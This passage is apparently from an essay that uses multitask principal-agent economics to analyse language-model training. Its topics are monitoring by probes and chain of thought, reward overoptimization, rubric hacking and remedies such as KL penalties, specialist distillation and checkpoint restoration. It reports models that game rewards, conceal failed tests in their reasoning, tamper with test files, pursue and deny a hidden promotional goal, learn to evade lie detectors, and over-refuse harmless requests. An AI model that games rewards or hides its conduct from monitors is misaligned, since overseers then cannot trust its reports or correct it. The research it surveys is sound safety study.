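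A developer also needs to know what to look for. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have raised it by 0.108. Monitoring therefore has the same gap as grading, since a probe for lies about tool results may miss a kind of deception that nobody thought to look for.

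### Reading the written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to interpret than activations. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), when models exploit flaws in their rewards, their reasoning often describes the exploit explicitly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rated whether a person could follow the reasoning of several leading models and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same output. The models scored high on both. But the ratings describe how models reason by default, and the researchers warn that they don't replace tests of deliberate evasion.

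A model's reasoning can be uninformative even when nobody has put pressure on it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models on rewards that contradicted the prompt. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned a reward. The trained models exceeded the limit every time, sometimes threefold, though their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across three tasks and three models, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward.

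We would expect this from Turner's account of reward. Training updates can make long answers more likely without making the model think about reward, so a monitor may find no plan to exploit the reward in what the model writes. But these rewards were unusually perverse. Ordinary flawed rewards are consistent with the prompt most of the time, so the 18% figure may not apply to them.

Pressure to save tokens also affects what a monitor can read. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a length penalty and had another model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On a science test, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The loss is modest, but it comes from a penalty that developers add for reasons unrelated to oversight.

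### When the signal becomes part of the reward

The informativeness principle seems to imply that developers should use these signals to reward models as well as to monitor them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this for factual accuracy, which is expensive to grade because someone has to look up every claim. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in a model's answers. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself, and the rest came from the corrections. Scoring a correction this way was about 90 times cheaper than using a grader with web search.

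Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. Employers face the same difficulty with workers, so it does not set AI apart from the economic theory. Suppose the repairman leaves a note after 90% of the inspections he carries out and after 10% of those he skips. A note is then strong evidence of an inspection. If his employer starts paying for notes, he may leave one every time, and a note is then no longer evidence that he inspected the machine.

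The informativeness principle still holds in this example, because it implies that the notes should now get no weight. But the employer has to judge how informative the signal will be once pay depends on it, and past records don't show that. Holmstrom and Milgrom already allow for this kind of manipulation, so a monitor that stops working well once developers train on it is evidence for the analogy with employment.

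Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, show what is at stake. In their experiment an honest answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is less than 1 once p is above one third. A fixed detector that caught half of all lies would thus be enough to make honesty pay. The calculation no longer holds if p changes as the model learns. In practice, training could lead to either honesty or evasion, and models became honest when the detector was accurate enough or the KL penalty strong enough.

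Anwar and colleagues reward a model's reasoning for being informative about its output, without giving the model any feedback from a monitor. They compare how probable the output is after the reasoning that preceded it and after other reasoning the model wrote for the same prompt. They tried this on a model whose reasoning concealed that its programs failed hidden tests. The share of these failures that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the share of failures caught to only 3.9%. The experiment shows that developers can improve the signal they get from a model's reasoning as well as damage it, although the monitor still missed most of the failures.

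For now, reasoning models seem to have limited control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI found that they struggle to control it even when told that someone is monitoring it. Larger models have more control, but control declines as models reason for longer.

### Whether better tools would end hidden action

Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that hidden action is a temporary problem because better technology will let a supervisor observe everything an agent does. The probe results partly support this objection, since the probes improved with more training data and, for the most part, with larger models.

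Rauba and colleagues reply that seeing a model's internal states "would not ensure reliable inference of agent intent". For example, the model that promoted a cloud provider had learned to do so only for business customers. When it denied the goal to customers on the free tier, the probe flagged just 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this setting the model may not represent itself as having the goal. If so, the probe worked correctly, but a developer who relied on it would still have missed that the model promoted the provider to business customers.

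However, the economic theory doesn't require the principal to know the agent's intent. A school that could see how well a teacher taught every skill could pay her for teaching all of them without knowing what she wanted. Intent matters when a developer has to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has observed. Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction about lie detectors. They consider it plausible to use them as one auditing tool among several, but think that using them to support confident claims about what a model believes is well out of reach.

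Rauba and colleagues also argue that monitoring stops being practical when it takes longer than the task, and that without such demands on time there would be little reason to delegate. Probes that use little compute weaken this argument because they can scan every step of a long run. The argument still partly holds, since someone has to investigate the alarms and decide whether unflagged work is any good. Judging quality is increasingly the most demanding part for a developer, and a more detailed record doesn't make it easier.

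### What the user can see

A user who receives only the output is much closer to the principal in the economic theory. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the theory to organizations that adopt language models. Before adoption, they don't know what the model is like (hidden characteristics). Afterwards, they can't see what it does (hidden actions), and checking its output serves the same purpose as a management board in a company.

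Users can't run probes on a model they reach over the internet, and providers may hide its reasoning. Users can send the same request twice, but they can't be sure the same model handled it with the same settings. If the provider charges by the token, users could easily mistake padding for diligence. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* predicts that AI agents will delegate more and more work to other agents, which would put the delegating agent in the user's position.

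In the dispute over whether Claude Code was thinking less or only showing less of its reasoning, Anthropic could check its own records, but its customers had to rely on what the company told them.

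## Whether the theory's remedies work in training

If multitask theory describes training well, its advice to employers should also work for developers. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several remedies for an employer whose pay for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work, and four of them have rough counterparts in training.

| Remedy | Why it works on an employee | Nearest practice in training |
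|---|---|---|
| Weaker incentives | Measured work draws less effort away from unmeasured work | Stopping early, a KL penalty, a smaller reward weight |
| Separate jobs | Nobody holds both measured and unmeasured duties | Specialist models, or training on one subject at a time |
| Limits on outside activities | The employee's time has fewer competing uses | Fewer tools and permissions |
| Better measures | The employer can pay for more of the work | Rubrics and added graders |

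A remedy may also work in training for some other reason, and the theory is then a poor guide to when it will fail.

### Stopping early

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on weak incentives in training, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They optimized language models against a small reward model, the proxy, and used the large model's score as the true reward.

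One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. They measured the strength of the selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The true reward, counted from the level of ordinary answers, follows the curve

d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero when d = 10. The selected answers are then no better than ordinary ones, although the proxy still prefers them. These values only illustrate the shape, because d grows very slowly with n. Choosing among 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a d of about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further, they fitted d(a − b·log d), which also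 rises and then falls.

A KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from that point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise associates smaller penalties with more reward hacking.

Weakening the incentive therefore helps, but not for the reason the theory gives. On Gao and colleagues' curve, the first bit of incentive brings the most benefit. In the theory, it does the most damage when an employee's cost depends only on total effort, because even a tiny bonus makes the employee drop the unpaid task. Developers train a reward model on answers from an early version of the language model, and the reward model's scores are most reliable for similar answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human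 Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a way to keep the language model's answers where those scores are reliable, and adds that the penalty also limits what the model can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage without correcting the reward model.

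Later work has extended the curve to other methods but has not found a distance that is safe for every model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. But in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters deteriorated severely at distances where a smaller and a larger one did not immediately collapse. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that if a measure is inaccurate only for the best answers, results may look acceptable at a small distance and collapse at a larger one.

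### Smaller reward weights

An employer who wants less of one duty can pay less for it, but in training a smaller reward may change nothing. GRPO, a common training algorithm, scores several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Halving every reward halves both the differences and the standard deviation, so the update stays the same.

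Lowering the weight of one of two rewards can change a model's behaviour, but the cut may have to be large. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They wanted correctness to come first, but the length reward was easier to earn. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

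Economic theory would lead us to expect this threshold. Suppose that keeping to the limit lowers the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, which loses 0.3 of expected reward. Keeping to the limit is then worthwhile at a length weight of 0.5 but not at 0.25. Changing the weight matters only if it crosses 0.3, where the better choice changes.

Liu and colleagues got better results by rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct. With their own algorithm, which standardizes each reward separately, this condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before this training. It also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear contract can't include such a condition, because it pays for each measure separately.

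### What a fixed wage would mean

A fixed wage, the weakest possible incentive, relies on the home contractor's willingness to divide his time as the owner asks. In training, if every answer gets the same reward, the algorithm has no differences to reinforce and the model does not change. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is therefore to stop training and tell the model what to do.

How well that works depends on whether earlier training taught the model to follow instructions, and developers often teach this with strong rewards. The AI company Reflection describes such training in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each task combined an ordinary request with a constraint that a program could check, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words. When the reward depended only on the program's check, the model learned to evade the request. Reflection therefore gave a reward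 only if a judge model also classified the answer as addressing the request. Developers run into a multitask problem in producing the cooperation that Holmstrom and Milgrom can take for granted in a contractor.

### Separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an employer who can divide many small tasks between two identical workers. The employer should assign the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and assign the rest to the other, with weaker incentives. The worker with strong incentives then has no poorly measured duties to neglect.

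Reflection similarly trained two expert models for Beam, one on programming, mathematics and other agentic tasks, and the other on conversation, safety and recognizing the limits of its knowledge. It then combined them into a third model, the student, by on-policy distillation. The student generates an answer, and the expert for that type of task supplies its probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the expert's.

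| Test | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 80.6 | not reported | 81.1 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 43.4 | not reported | 40.2 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | not reported | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual questions, index) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The combined model roughly matched the better expert on most tests. It learned entirely from the experts' probabilities, with no reward for results, so it had no equivalent of the old bonus. The theory predicts that a single worker with that bonus and both sets of duties would neglect the unmeasured ones. Separation worked here because it produced two good examples to copy, whereas an employer can't make a third worker by copying the habits of two others.

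The need for specialists is less clear. In *MMVistaReason* (2026), reinforcement learning on all domains together raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.8 to 71.3, while training specialists and distilling them raised it to 72.3 or 72.8, depending on the variant. For a 9-billion-parameter model, joint training gave 73.2 and distillation 74.2 or 74.4. However, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that joint training recovered most of the specialists' gains in all eight combinations of model and setting. According to that paper, the advantage of specialists is that developers can revise the training for one domain without retuning the others. That makes the developers' work easier but is unrelated to the model's incentives.

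Developers can also average the specialists' parameters, which takes much less computation. In the same experiments, averaging kept 99.0% of the specialists' gains in a model with 8 billion parameters and 87.3% in one with 1.7 billion. But averaging can fail badly. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a model made by averaging five specialists with equal weights scored 0.9 on a test of tool use, compared with 5.3 for a model without any merging. Repeated merging combined with distillation raised the score to 69.3.

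Training one model on each subject in turn creates a different problem. The order may affect the result, according to *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which found that training on mathematics after conversation did more damage than the reverse. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain may degrade another, in both parameter averaging and sequential supervised training.

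Dividing the work also leaves conflicts between tasks within each job. During reinforcement learning, Beam's alignment expert became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% worse at complying with harmless ones. In the distilled model, refusals fell by 4.4% and compliance recovered by 9.9%. Training measured and rewarded both behaviors, but harmful prompts outnumbered harmless ones by five to one in the safety data, which may have favored refusal.

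Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can't always make different workers responsible for quantity and quality, because the same worker can trade care for speed. The correctness and readability of a program are also hard to separate, since whoever writes a line determines both. A developer could have a second model rewrite the finished program for clarity and then rerun the tests, but the rewrite could introduce faults that the tests don't cover.

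### Limits on outside activities

An employer can also make work more attractive by forbidding other uses of the employee's time. Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the employer, and t hours of personal phone calls are worth 1.5t − ½t² to the employee. She makes calls until another hour of them is worth no more to her than the performance pay for an hour of work.

At a pay rate of 0.75, she spends 0.75 hours on calls, which are worth about 0.84 to her and cost the firm 0.75, so it is better to allow them. At a rate of 0.25, she spends 1.25 hours on calls, which are worth about 1.09 to her but cost the firm 1.25, so it is better to ban them. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should restrict outside activities most when performance pay is weak. They use this to explain why bureaucracies, where performance is hard to measure, have so many rules.

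This advice is backwards for AI. A language model has no personal business to take time from its work. Developers limit its tools and permissions to prevent damage, or to keep it away from the answers and the grader. If a tool gives the model access to the test files, a stronger reward makes it more likely that training will teach the model to tamper with them. The developer needs the tightest limits when the incentive is strongest. The theory recommends the opposite because it assumes that outside activities don't affect the performance measure.

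Removing tools can also help because an agent with fewer tools has far fewer qualities to check, as in Wang and Huang's model. That benefit comes from easier evaluation, not from redirected effort as the theory proposes. To test the theory's explanation, researchers could remove a tool that affects neither the assigned work nor its score and see whether the agent does the work better. An improvement would suggest that the tool had been competing for something the agent needed.

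### Better measures

When a program can check the neglected quality, adding a measure of it works much as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write programs, rewarding it for passing tests and for short, correct answers. On the CodeContests benchmark, the share of programs that failed to compile or crashed fell from 29.7% to 13.2%, though no reward addressed such errors directly. Adding a reward for running without errors reduced the share to 2.5%, and the pass rate hardly changed. On another benchmark, Taco, the added reward reduced errors from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%, so avoiding errors and passing tests may compete on some problems.

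To train for qualities that no program can check, developers often have a judge model grade each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

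This looks like multitask distortion, but a shortage of effort doesn't explain it, since the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to things it should avoid. Each added statement was another chance to earn credit, so the rubric in effect penalized brevity, as in the theory of flawed measures. This explanation rests on correlational evidence, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

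A more accurate judge solved only part of the problem. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The preference for the original model's answers still appeared with the strong judge, because the list of criteria it applied was incomplete.

Measures also need revision as the model changes. Reflection trained its alignment expert partly on tasks that required asking users for missing information, and the expert began asking needless questions in other conversations. Two additional graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content, reduced the problem. Human ratings collected every two weeks also showed that an answer's coverage mattered most in early versions, while focus became more important in later ones.

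How a developer combines criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. For tasks with about 22 criteria each, Reflection rewarded an answer only if it met all of them. This produced more answers that met every criterion than rewarding the average did. An average lets a model make up for a poor tone with better coverage. The all-or-nothing rule makes the listed criteria complements, since meeting one earns nothing unless the answer meets the others too, but it doesn't protect qualities that aren't on the list. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the interaction between tasks comes only from the agent's cost, whereas here the developer creates it through the reward.

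In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out 30% or 50% of the rubric criteria at each training step. They compared the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4 with 50% dropout and 50.4 without dropout. On medical questions, the scores were 30.1 and 28.2.

The economic theory doesn't explain why varying the criteria at random helps. The variation changes only the scale of the average incentive, so a risk-neutral worker would have no reason to behave differently. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they haven't established, that it helps because a trick aimed at one criterion is no longer reinforced at every step.

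### Repairs that no employer can make

Yang and colleagues' results also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to save the model during training and restore the best version. Without dropout, the medical score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the best score with 50% dropout was 31.5. Restoring the model from its peak would therefore have given nearly all of dropout's benefit on the medical score. The difference was larger on science questions, where the score peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it. An employer who cancels a bonus cannot restore the employee's old habits in the same way and can only hope that she returns to them.

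To use this repair, the developer has to know which version to restore, and can't tell that from the training score. In the medical experiment, the cheap judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's score had peaked. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In four training runs, the gap's movement correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with stronger judges' scores, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. But those judges also used the rubric, so a developer can't rely on the signal to detect problems with a quality that the rubric omits.

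Restoring an earlier version also discards whatever the model has learned since. A developer can avoid that by adding training on the neglected behavior. For example, rewarding refusals on unanswerable problems brought back the habit of admitting ignorance. Even without a way to measure the behavior, a developer can train the model on good examples of it, or on the probabilities of another model that already behaves that way. But someone still has to recognize good work to choose those examples or that other model.
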